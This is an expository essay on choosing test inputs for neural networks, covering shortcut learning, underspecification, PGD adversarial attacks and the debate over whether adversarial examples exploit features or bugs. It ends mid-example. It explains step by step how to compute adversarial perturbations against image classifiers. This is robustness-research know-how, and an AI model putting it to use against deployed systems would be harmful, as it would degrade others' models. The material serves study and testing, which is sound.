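# Adversarial perturbations and other ways of choosing test inputs for neural networks

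## What a learned rule is and what a test input can show about it

An adversarial perturbation is a very small change to an input that makes a neural network give a wrong answer. Testers find such changes by optimisation, and the best-known examples alter a photograph so slightly that a person sees no difference. Testers can also look for mistakes by changing something visible, such as the background of a photograph, by drawing ordinary inputs at random and counting the errors, or by reading through the errors in search of a pattern. The inputs a tester picks determine which conclusions about the network the results can support.

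A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. A training procedure sets those numbers by reducing the network's errors on labelled examples, so nobody writes down how the network should reach its answers. Developers then measure its accuracy on a test set, which normally comes from the same source as the training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) points out that a good result gives a guarantee about average performance on future data from that source, but does not show how the network gets its answers right.

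A network's learned rule is how its output depends on its input, described well enough to predict the output on new inputs. "It answers 'castle' when the sky is cloudy" describes a learned rule, unlike "it is right 99% of the time". A feature is any property of an input that a network can respond to, whether or not people can see or name it. *Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) describes a hypothetical network that separates pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the photo, since owners photograph their pets with phones and professionals photograph wildlife with better equipment. Such a network could be very accurate without responding to anything about the animal.

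A shortcut is a learned rule that works on the training data but uses something irrelevant to the task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects many real cases. One classifier of chest X-rays could identify which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token in the picture, and predicted pneumonia reasonably well from that hospital's usual rate of the disease. It performed worse on scans from hospitals not in its training data.

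### Castles, palaces and the sky

Suppose that a network has to tell photographs of castles from photographs of palaces, and that its developers intend it to do so by the shape of the building. Write s = +1 for a castle and s = −1 for a palace. Write c = +1 for a cloudy sky and c = −1 for a clear one. Castles in these photographs mostly stand under cloud and palaces under clear sky, so that c equals s in 99% of them. The network computes

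score = s + 2c + 0.01 × (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₀,₀₀₀)

and answers "castle" when the score is positive and "palace" when it is negative. Each p is the amount by which a tester has moved one pixel, so all 10,000 of them are zero in an untouched photograph. (In a real photograph the sky consists of pixels too. The example keeps the two apart so that their effects do not mix.) The fault has a real counterpart, for Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, deliberately trained image classifiers to use the sky in this way.

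An untouched castle under cloud scores 1 + 2 = 3. A castle under clear sky scores −1, a palace under cloud +1, and a palace under clear sky −3. The sky has twice the weight of the shape, so it always determines the sign of the score, while the shape affects only the distance from zero. On untouched photographs, the learned rule is "cloudy means castle", a shortcut that is right 99% of the time.

Suppose a second network, the shape network, has a score of 3s plus the same 10,000 pixel terms as the sky network. On the 99% of photographs where the sky matches the building, c equals s, so s + 2c equals 3s. The two networks therefore give the same scores and answers on those photographs, and they still do however anyone changes the pixels.

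| Input | Correct answer | Sky network | Shape network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castle under cloud, untouched | castle | 3, "castle" | 3, "castle" |
| The same castle, every pixel moved by 0.04 in the worst direction | castle | −1, "palace" | −1, "palace" |
| The same castle, every pixel moved by 0.04 up or down at random | castle | about 3, "castle" | about 3, "castle" |
| The same castle, sky cleared | castle | −1, "palace" | 3, "castle" |
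| A palace under the same cloud | palace | +1, "castle" | −3, "palace" |

Only the cleared sky and the substituted palace distinguish the two networks. An input helps to choose between candidate rules when the rules give different answers on it, so a wrong answer doesn't help if both rules would have produced it.

### Why the training data leave the rule open

A training set of 100 such photographs has a 37% chance (0.99 to the hundredth power) of containing no castle under clear sky and no palace under cloud. Such a set provides no basis for preferring the shape network to the sky network. A larger set will contain some exceptions, but the shortcut then lowers accuracy by only about one percentage point.

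Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, the moons at the top left or bottom right, and the moons were smaller. The network could therefore classify the pictures by shape, by the number of white pixels, or by position. No test on similar pictures can distinguish these three rules. When Geirhos and colleagues put the shapes in new positions, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned the position rule. Varying the size of the shapes would have tested for pixel counting.

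A training procedure that prefers simple rules may not learn the intended one, because a shortcut is often simpler. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives an example from graphs, which are networks of nodes and links. Every positive training example is a single ring with two marked nodes at opposite points, and every negative example is a pair of separate rings with one marked node on each. The rule "are the marked nodes connected?" fits every example. If the task was to tell one ring from two, the informative test input is a pair of rings with both marked nodes on the same ring.

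*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit, for numerical data, on how far more testing on the same kind of data can help. If two processes differ by a root-mean-square amount of at most d over the training range, and there are n observations with noise of standard deviation σ, then no test of the observations can reliably identify both processes when √n·d is small compared with σ. For any such test, including accuracy on held-out data, the probability of a correct identification is at most Φ(√n·d / 2σ) for at least one of the two processes, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 10,000 observations, σ = 1 and d = 0.001, the limit is Φ(0.05), or about 52%, which is hardly better than tossing a coin.

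The limit loosens with less noise or more observations, but a network can still go wrong with no noise at all. Aguilar and colleagues trained two networks of identical design on the function sin(x) between −π and π. One received x as its input, and the other received sin x and cos x. Both had an error of 0.3% inside the training range. Between π and 3π, the network given sin x and cos x stayed at 0.3%, while the other reached 155.9%. A polynomial can stay within about 1% of the sine wave over the training range and depart from it completely outside, so the data alone gave little reason to continue the curve one way rather than the other.

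Even the random seed, which sets the random numbers used to start training, can change the rule a large network learns. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their random seed. On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs barely predicted how it would compare with the others on the pixelated ones.

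D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this situation, which they call underspecification, from one in which the irrelevant feature improves accuracy on the training distribution. Their example of the second is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks reflect a doctor's judgement, which may rest on information that is not in the image, so the most accurate predictor on that data has to use them. The castle network is a case of underspecification because it could have scored perfectly using shape alone, but training produced a different rule.

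If ordinary data seldom separate the candidates, a tester can build inputs that do. Golan and colleagues compared nine models that recognise handwritten digits, taking them in pairs. For each pair they started from random noise and adjusted the image step by step until one model recognised, say, a 7 and the other a 3. A person cannot agree with both, so the person's answer is evidence against at least one of the models. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (2022) applied the idea to judgements of how alike two faces are. Pairs of faces chosen because the models disagreed about them identified the best of six models of human judgement, which randomly drawn pairs could not do. A second, independently generated set of chosen pairs identified the same model.

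### Four ways of choosing inputs

Methods that start from rival models need a set of them, but a tester usually has one network and no list of the rules it might have learned. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, notes that test inputs are either sampled from collected data or produced by a deliberate procedure. The four methods below include both kinds.

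A tester who uses small adversarial perturbations fixes a budget, ε, for the largest change allowed, such as the most that any one pixel may move. An optimisation procedure then searches for the most damaging change within that budget, usually by following the network's gradient. With ε = 0.04, the worst choice lowers every pixel term together. Each of the 10,000 pixels contributes only 0.0004, but the castle's score falls by 4, from 3 to −1. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) showed that the total effect can grow with the number of pixels even though the largest change to any single pixel stays fixed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found real networks to be unusually non-linear in adversarial directions, so the toy sum illustrates how small changes can accumulate but does not model a real network's interior. The flipped answer is good evidence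 that the network responds to the pixel terms, which have no bearing on the task. It is no evidence about whether the network uses the sky, because the shape network flips at the same budget. Resistance to perturbation does not indicate a better rule either. A network with the score s plus the pixel terms judges by shape and gets every untouched photograph right, yet its answer can be flipped at any budget above 0.01, whereas the sky network's answer on a cloudy castle does not change until 0.03.

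A semantic perturbation is a visible or readable change to something meaningful in an input, such as background, pose, or a number in a question. Clearing the sky over the castle lowers the score from 3 to −1 although the building is still a castle, so the change exposes the rule directly. The tester can also change something that should affect the answer, such as replacing the castle with a palace under the same cloud. The score is then +1, so the network still answers "castle". This is an invariance failure, meaning that the network's answer stays the same when the correct answer changes. A search for small changes that flip the network's answer would never find it. The weakness of semantic changes is that someone usually has to think of them. A tester who suspected the windows or the trees could edit many photographs without finding anything wrong.

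Random sampling means drawing test inputs from a stated distribution without looking at how the network responds. If 1% of the photographs are exceptions, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one, and a sample of a thousand will yield about ten errors, though anything from four to sixteen would be unremarkable. The tester doesn't need to suspect beforehand that the sky matters, but the exceptions must be present in the distribution. If every castle stood under cloud and every palace under clear sky, a sample of any size would show perfect accuracy. A tester can also draw the pixel changes at random. Changes of ±0.04 with random signs largely cancel, and they shift the score by about 0.04 (0.0004 times the square root of 10,000). Changing the network's answer for the cloudy castle would take a shift 75 times as large, which random changes never produce in practice.

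In manual inspection, people read a network's errors, examples or outputs to guess its rule. Someone comparing the ten misread photographs can see that each has the wrong sky, clear over the castles and cloudy over the palaces. Ten photographs are enough to suggest a rule about the sky, but they fit a rule about shadows equally well, because clear skies come with hard shadows. Editing the sky and leaving the shadows unchanged would tell the two rules apart. Inspection is also limited to features people can perceive, so studying the photographs would not suggest the pixel terms.

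### The oracle problem

A tester has to know the right answer to call another answer wrong. In software engineering, a "test oracle" is any procedure that distinguishes correct behaviour from incorrect. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term to William Howden's 1978 work and observe that a human being is the last resort when no automatic oracle is adequate. For neural networks, the oracle problem is the difficulty of knowing the correct answer for an input that someone has generated and nobody has labelled. This is awkward because people build such networks to answer questions whose answers they do not already have.

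Methods of choosing test inputs differ in how they establish the correct label. With random sampling, people label each photograph, which costs money but establishes its label directly. The other common method is to change a labelled photograph in a way that should leave the label correct, a property known as label preservation. Small perturbations are expected to preserve the label because they are small. Dunn and colleagues point out that tests that keep every pixel within ε of its value in a labelled example can reveal only violations of the requirement that changes of up to ε should not matter. Clearing the sky changes pixels by far more than any such limit allows, so the argument for keeping the label is instead that weather does not affect whether a building is a castle or a palace.

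Metamorphic testing, which T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed in 1998, checks a relation that correct answers must satisfy, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct answer. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) illustrates it with squaring. A number and its negative must have the same square, and a tester can check this for any number without knowing the square. Similarly, a tester can change the sky in an unlabelled photograph and require the network's answer to stay the same. The sky network fails every time because its two answers differ, which means at least one of them is wrong. The test would miss a network that always answered "castle", because its answers would never differ.

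Relations are also harder to guarantee in language than in arithmetic. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) ran 561,267 such tests on three language models. A manual check of 937 apparent violations found that about 60% were real faults. Most of the false alarms came from the method's limits on text, where a rewording meant to preserve the meaning may change it.

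### Whether a failure exists, how often, and by what rule

A tester may want to know whether a failure exists, how often it occurs, or what rule explains it. The first is the easiest to establish, because it takes only one input that the network gets wrong and whose correct answer is confirmed. The perturbed castle, the castle with the cleared sky, or any one of the ten misclassified photographs is enough.

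A network's error rate depends on the distribution of inputs it is tested on, so the same network can have very different error rates. The sky network is wrong on 1% of untouched photographs. Under the worst perturbation with ε = 0.04, it is wrong on all of them, because every photograph it had classified correctly had a score of 3 or −3, and a shift of 4 is enough to change the sign. Random changes of the same size to each pixel leave the error rate at 1%. Only the figure for untouched photographs estimates how the network will do on more photographs like them. *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* similarly cautions that accuracy on inputs chosen to make models disagree can be used to compare models but is not an absolute measure of any one model's performance.

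Finding a rule is a separate task from measuring how often it applies. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), a study of how to describe differences between two language models, scores each proposed description on fresh data for frequency and accuracy. Frequency is the share of cases in which the described behaviour appears, and accuracy is the share of those cases in which the description points to the right model. For the sky and shape networks, the description "when sky and building conflict, the sky network follows the sky" has an accuracy of 100% even though its frequency is only 1%.

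A correlation in the data also doesn't establish that the network has learned a rule. If half the photographs show castles and the exceptions fall equally on both sides, a cloudy photograph shows a castle 99% of the time, even if the network ignores the sky. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, therefore first looks for features that correlate with the label and then tests which of them the trained classifier relies on.

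The surest way to test which feature a model relies on is to vary the candidate features separately. Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026) did this in *Which Differences Matter?* with language models that apply a stated rule to a set of records. In one example, they made four questions by pairing each of two rules with each of two sets of records, chosen so that changing either the rule or the records changed the correct answer. Two models each got half the questions right, so accuracy could not distinguish them, but their patterns of answers did. One gave the same answer to all four questions, and the other changed its answer only when the records changed. The same design works on the castles. If we photograph a castle and a palace, each under cloud and under clear sky, the network that relies on the sky will get two of the four photographs right, and its answers will change only when the sky changes.

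Even a well-supported description holds only for the kind of input that produced it. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) treats its validated descriptions as statistical indicators that depend on the prompts used and may combine several correlated cues. "Cloudy means castle" predicts every output of the sky network on untouched photographs, but it fails on every cloudy castle once an adversary can change the pixels by 0.04. A description that also covers those inputs has to include the pixel terms.

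## Small adversarial perturbations

In the castle example, every pixel has the same small weight, so lowering all the pixels is obviously the most damaging perturbation. In a real image classifier, the effect of one pixel depends on the others, so the tester has to search for the most damaging perturbation.

### Searching within a budget

The search uses the network's loss, written L(θ, x, y), where θ stands for the network's weights, x for the input and y for the correct label. The loss is close to zero when the network gives the correct label a high probability, and it grows as that probability falls. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the tester's problem as

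maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over every δ in S

where δ is the perturbation and S is the set of changes that the budget allows. A budget that limits how far any single pixel may move uses what mathematicians call the ℓ∞ norm. The other common choice, the ℓ2 norm, limits the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes, so one pixel can move a long way if the rest stay nearly still. Numbers in the two norms are not comparable. Budgets such as 8/255 are in ℓ∞: digital images usually store each colour value on a scale from 0 to 255, and the tester may move each value by eight of those levels.

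Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a large network in reasonable time. The standard approximation method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which works as follows under an ℓ∞ budget.

1. Start at the photograph itself, or at a random point inside the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For each pixel, the gradient shows whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
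3. Move every pixel by a small step, α, in the direction that increases the loss.
4. If any pixel is now further than ε from its original value, bring it back to exactly ε. This is the projection.
5. Go back to the gradient and repeat for a fixed number of rounds. A careful tester also restarts from other random points and keeps the most damaging result.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, one round is

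xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

With ε = 0.04 and α = 0.01, the cloudy castle's score on the sky network falls from 3 to 2, 1, 0 and −1 in four rounds. A fifth round would bring the total change to each pixel to 0.05, and the projection would reduce it to 0.04. A single step of 0.04 would have lowered the score by the same amount, because the score is a plain sum and its gradient is the same everywhere. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced that one-step method. In a real network the gradient changes as the input changes, so many small steps usually find a more damaging perturbation than one large step. A tester who wants a particular wrong label can run a targeted version, which lowers the loss for that label.

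To test how well PGD approximates the worst perturbation, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). The searches ended at widely separated points, but the losses there were nearly the same, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other method relying on gradients alone would do much better, but acknowledged that their searches could have missed an isolated and much worse perturbation. Failing to find an error is therefore weaker evidence than finding one, and stronger attacks have since found errors that PGD missed. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured the accuracy of one kind of CIFAR-10 classifier as 14.35% under PGD and 12.37% under AutoAttack, a later combination of several attacks.

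Developers can use the same search to make a network more resistant. In adversarial training, they replace each training image with the most damaging version that PGD can find and adjust the weights to reduce the loss on that version. Mądry and colleagues' best networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 against their strongest attacks. Many experiments below compare adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones.

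### What a flipped answer leaves open

If the budget is too small to change what the picture shows, a successful search proves that the network makes an error very close to a correctly classified input. It does not identify the rule behind the error, since the sky and shape networks both failed at the same budget.

Such an error has at least two possible explanations, and the flipped answer alone doesn't show which is right. The perturbation may have altered a faint pattern that helps predict the label, in which case other networks trained on the same data will probably rely on that pattern too. Or the error may depend on a quirk of one set of weights, in which case it would vanish if the developers retrained the network from another random seed.

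### Features that a small change can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that predictive patterns in the data account for much of this vulnerability. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. For a task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, they distinguish three cases.

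- A feature is ρ-useful if the average of y·f(x) over the data is at least ρ, where ρ is positive.
- It is γ-robustly useful if that average is still at least γ, for a positive γ, after an adversary has chosen, for every input, the allowed perturbation that makes y·f(x + δ) as small as possible.
- It is a useful, non-robust feature if it is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0.

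Suppose the castle photographs also carry a faint pattern across their pixels, of height +0.01 in 90% of the castles and −0.01 in the other 10%, with the proportions reversed for palaces. Dividing the height by 0.01 gives a feature f that is always +1 or −1. Its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An adversary who can move every pixel by 0.04 can shift f by 4 in the wrong direction, which lowers the average to 0.8 − 4 = −3.2. The pattern is therefore a useful but non-robust feature. A network that learned it would gain accuracy on ordinary photographs but lose more than that gain under attack.

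The sky is also a useful feature, at 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. No change of 0.04 per pixel can turn a clear sky into a cloudy one, so its robust usefulness is also 0.98. "Robust" here means only that small perturbations cannot reverse the feature, so a shortcut can be as robust as the intended rule.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real photographs contain both kinds of feature by trying to filter one kind out. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they recorded the activations in an adversarially trained network's last layer before the output. They then took a second training image, chosen without regard to its label, and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent until the network's activations nearly matched the recorded ones. They gave the adjusted image the label of the first image. Features that the adversarially trained network ignored should then have had no connection with the labels. As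 a control, they built another training set in the same way from an ordinary network. They trained new networks on each set by ordinary methods and tested them on the original test photographs, with these results under ℓ2 budgets.

| Training | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the original photographs | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on the original photographs | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
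| Ordinary, on images filtered through the adversarially trained network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, on images filtered through the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the training images raised accuracy at ε = 0.25 from 4.49% to 48.20%, so the ordinary network's vulnerability must come partly from the data.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, which is more striking. For each training photograph, they chose a different class, such as "cat" for a photograph of a dog. They then ran targeted PGD for 100 steps, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, to make an ordinary network classify the picture as "cat". They stored the altered picture, which still looks like a dog to people, with the label "cat". After altering the whole training set this way, they trained a new network on it and tested that network on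 unmodified photographs with their correct labels.

To a person, the labels in the training set are wrong, and anyone who learned from them would fail the test. When Ilyas and colleagues chose the false labels at random, the new network still scored 63.3% on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, where guessing would score 10%. On a version of ImageNet reduced to nine groups of animals, with an ℓ2 budget of 3, it scored 87.9%. Networks trained on the original photographs scored 95.3% and 96.6%, respectively. Only the perturbations connected the pictures with their labels, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real cats and dogs.

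One gap in that reasoning is that, even with random labels, visible features might leak into the perturbations in diluted form, as Gabriel Goh pointed out. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) explain how in *Discussion and Author Responses*. For example, a robust feature might be +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a budget that allows a change of 0.1. With random labels, the feature starts out uncorrelated with the label. PGD then moves it by 0.1 towards whatever label the picture has received, which raises the correlation to about 0.1, and a network could learn to recognise cats from that alone.

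In a second version of the experiment, Ilyas and colleagues gave all the pictures in each class the label of the next class on the list. Visible features then strongly predicted the wrong label, and a change of 0.1 cannot reverse them. A network that relied on those features would get nearly every test photograph wrong. The network trained on these pictures scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the reduced ImageNet, so it had learned from the perturbations even though the visible features also predicted the training labels.

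Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) replicated the result on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, obtaining 62.0% with random labels and 33.4% with shifted ones.

Ilyas and colleagues used the same idea to explain why a perturbation computed for one network often fools another. They trained five network designs on the shifted labels. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from the perturbations, as one would expect if designs differ in how readily they pick up the same non-robust features.

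The experiment shows that perturbations found by PGD on an ordinary network tend to alter patterns that the network uses to get its correct answers. This result is about tens of thousands of perturbations taken together, and the experiment does not show what any one of them altered. It also does not describe the patterns in words that would let a person predict the network's next answer. A tester who wants to know the rule the network learned finds out little more than that part of it concerns faint patterns in the pixels.

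### Perturbations that carry nothing to learn

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that the outcome depends on how the tester searches. PGD follows the gradient towards the target class, and if aeroplanes usually appear against blue sky, that gradient may well make a picture of a dog slightly bluer. Nakkiran wanted perturbations without any such content. He trained ten more networks of the same design from different random seeds, and at each step changed the picture so as to reduce

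L(f, x, target) + average over the ten networks fᵢ of L(fᵢ, x, y)

The loss on the left falls when f, the network under attack, gives the wrong answer, and the average on the right stays low only while the other ten networks give the correct one. Any pattern that all eleven networks recognise would raise the average, so the search has to fool f in some other way.

With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the target network 98.6% of the time, compared with 99.6% for ordinary PGD. They fooled a freshly trained network 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for PGD. Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with shifted labels. A network trained on the new perturbations scored 2.5% on the correctly labelled test set and 75.9% when he shifted the test labels in the same way as the training labels, so it had learned to match the visible content to the wrong labels, as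 a person would.

Engstrom and colleagues say that networks trained on their shifted labels preferred the non-robust features to the visible ones, but Nakkiran's results with ordinary PGD were mixed. With an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, the network favored the non-robust features, scoring 33.2% on the correct labels and 27.3% on the shifted ones. With the ℓ∞ budget, it favored the visible features, scoring 23.7% on the correct labels and 40.4% on the shifted ones. It seems well established that a network can learn non-robust features when visible ones are present, but which it prefers depends on the settings.

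Networks may become vulnerable to small perturbations by memorising wrong labels, as one did in a toy problem built by Nakkiran. He made images that were entirely black or entirely white, apart from a little noise in the pixels, and gave 10% of them the wrong label. A simple classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel on this task. But when he trained a standard image network on 10,000 such images until it fitted 99.9% of them, including the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel was enough to alter its classification of almost every test image. The network was robust when he stopped training after one pass through the data. The data contained no faint predictive pattern that could account for the fragility.

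Nakkiran also objects that, under the definition of a non-robust feature, every dataset has such features. In the castle example from the previous section, one network adds the pixel terms to the shape, s, and its whole score can be treated as one feature. On untouched photographs the score equals s and is perfectly useful. A change of slightly more than 0.01 per pixel can reverse it, so it counts as useful and non-robust, although the pixel terms predict nothing. Engstrom and colleagues concede that the definition admits such mixtures, but answer that the experiment with shifted labels excludes them. Perturbing such a score would alter only the useless part, and a network trained on the result could not have reached 43.7%. I think this is right as far as it goes, but it means that the argument depends on the experiment rather than the definition.

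The two sides agreed on more than their papers' titles suggest. Engstrom and colleagues accepted that some adversarial examples are bugs and said they had never meant to deny it. They maintained only that removing the bugs would leave the non-robust features in place. Nakkiran accepted that standard PGD finds features.

### Usefulness under other ways of training

All of these networks learned from labelled pictures, so it remains unclear whether non-robust features carry information about the pictures that is useful outside the labelling task. Li and colleagues tested this with three methods that need no labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar internal descriptions to altered copies of one image, masked image modelling trains it to fill in missing patches, and diffusion trains it to remove noise. For each method, Li and colleagues trained a network on images filtered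 to contain mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, then fitted a simple linear classifier to its internal descriptions. They divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy that the same method reached with natural images.

On CIFAR-10, robust features kept at least 0.791 of the natural accuracy under every training method. Non-robust features did well under training with labels, but fell to 0.433 under contrastive learning and to 0.307 under the least favourable method. Non-robust features taken from a contrastive network gave 60.0% accuracy when another contrastive network learned from them, but only 18.7% under training with labels. Adversarial examples transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same.

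Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method rather than real features. This limits the claim of Ilyas and colleagues but does not refute it. A tester examining a classifier trained on labels wants to know which features that classifier uses, and a feature that would be useless to a diffusion model may still determine the classifier's output. But the tester can no longer assume that the perturbation has revealed something about cats that any good model would learn.

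Li and colleagues raised a second doubt, about the images filtered through an adversarially trained network. Networks trained on these images without labels had almost no resistance to AutoAttack, with accuracy as low as 0.23% at ε = 4/255. They inferred that robust features alone do not make a network robust. Crawford and colleagues found a similar weakness when training with labels. At ε = 8/255, accuracy was 61.6% for an adversarially trained network but 2.0% for one trained on the filtered images. However, they suggest that non-robust features had survived the filtering or come back during training, because most of the successful attacks on the second network used predictive patterns. On this account, the filtering failed to isolate robust features, so the gap is not evidence about what such features could do.

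### Separating features from bugs

If PGD can exploit both predictive patterns and quirks, a tester needs a way to tell which of the two a given perturbation exploits. Crawford and colleagues use the second term of Nakkiran's formula for this. They train four more networks with the same design, data and procedure as the attacked network but different random seeds, and average the probabilities that the four assign to each class. If the perturbation altered a pattern in the data, the average should shift, because the other networks will have learned the pattern too. If it exploited a quirk of the attacked network, the average should barely move. Crawford and colleagues call this second kind of perturbation an adversarial bug.

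They measure the shift by the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The raw distance depends on how confident the networks are in general, so they divide it by a typical value:

JSΔ = (distance between the average outputs for the original and the perturbed image) ÷ (mean distance between the average outputs for two natural images, one from each of the two classes)

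Suppose a perturbation makes the attacked network call a dog a cat. If the outputs of the four other networks shift by 0.04, and their outputs for real dogs and real cats differ by 0.8 on average, JSΔ is 0.05. A value of 1 would mean that the perturbation changed their outputs as much as replacing the dog with a cat.

The table gives the share of successful attacks with JSΔ below 0.05 on CIFAR-10. Sharpness-aware training, in the middle column, looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly.

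| Budget (ℓ∞) | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 51.4% | 9.2% | – |
| 3/255 | 32.3% | 8.0% | – |
| 5/255 | 10.4% | 1.8% | 29.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 26.1% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 18.1% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 2.3% |

On the ordinary network, about half of the successful attacks at the smallest budget were bugs by this criterion, and almost none of those at 8/255 were. Exploiting a quirk often takes a smaller change to the photograph than reversing a predictive pattern does, but once the budget allows the reversal, PGD tends to find that instead. So the smallest perturbation that flips an answer is the one most likely to reflect a quirk of a single set of weights rather than the learned rule.

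These figures depend on the threshold. At 1/255, the share is 23.1% with a threshold of 0.01 and 64.3% with 0.10, and Crawford and colleagues expect bugs and features to lie on a continuum. The columns also can't be used to rank the networks, because they count only successful attacks. At 8/255, the adversarially trained network still classified 61.6% of images correctly, compared with 0.7% for the ordinary one.

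Sharpness-aware training removed most of the bugs but did not make the features harder to reverse. The average perturbation needed to alter a predictive pattern was 0.013 per pixel (about 3/255) for both the ordinary and the sharpness-aware network, and 0.051 (about 13/255) for the adversarially trained one. A developer could therefore eliminate many errors caused by small perturbations without reducing the network's reliance on non-robust features.

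Crawford and colleagues checked the measure in two ways. First, they repeated the mislabelling experiment with perturbations built by Nakkiran's method, and test accuracy fell from 62.0% to 11.3% for random labels and from 33.4% to 7.8% for shifted ones, which is about the level of guessing or below. Second, they made perturbed images with a budget of 16/255 and altered them with the same kinds of random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes that they had applied to the training images. A network trained with these changes should respond to features that survive them. After the changes, the network still gave ordinary PGD images their false label 95.1% of the time. It gave images built not to transfer their false label 3.9% of the time and the correct label 85.7% of the time.

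The second check needs no extra networks, but it works only if training included such alterations and they were strong enough. The ensemble measure makes a stronger assumption, that networks differing only in their seed learn nearly the same features. This may not always hold, since D'Amour and colleagues found that the seed can change the rule a network learns. If its seed leads one network to learn a predictive pattern that the others don't, JSΔ will be low and the pattern will count as a bug. Crawford and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may fail when training runs vary greatly. A high JSΔ may also mislead, since all five networks learned from labels and may share the kind of shortcut that Li and colleagues describe.

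### Changes that ought to matter

PGD searches only for answers that change, so it misses invariance failures such as the palace that the sky network called a castle.

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) called an input an "invariance-based adversarial example" if it has been altered so that its correct label changes but the network's output does not. To produce such inputs, they built an image classifier that can run backwards. Its last layer holds as many numbers as the image. One thousand of these, one for each ImageNet class, determine the answer, and the rest don't affect it. They combined the thousand numbers from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same thousand probabilities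 as the first.

The classifier was about as accurate as ResNet-18, a common standard design, with an ImageNet error rate of 29.5% compared with 30.4%. A gradient search produced nearly the same effect on ResNet-152, which cannot be run backwards. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the effect to the usual training loss, which does not reward a network for using more features of an object once a few of them predict the label.

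Feather and colleagues (2023) studied a related kind of input, the model metamer, which a network treats as equivalent to a natural image or sound but people cannot recognise. Metamers show that whatever determines the network's response can be present in an input in which a person recognises nothing. They do not demonstrate a wrong answer as Jacobsen and colleagues' pictures do, because a metamer has no obvious correct label.

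Without a limit on the size of the change, the distinction between too much sensitivity and too little depends partly on the starting image. A picture that looks like a dog but is classified as a cat is an invariance failure if the tester started with a cat, and an ordinary misclassification if the tester started with a dog. When changes are small, the two kinds of failure are distinct. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives a case where the test for each kind finds what the other test misses. The task is to decide whether a point in 500 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 1.3 with the same centre. The paper's classifier measures the distance from the centre but ignores ten of the 500 coordinates, and it is right on almost all ordinary test points.

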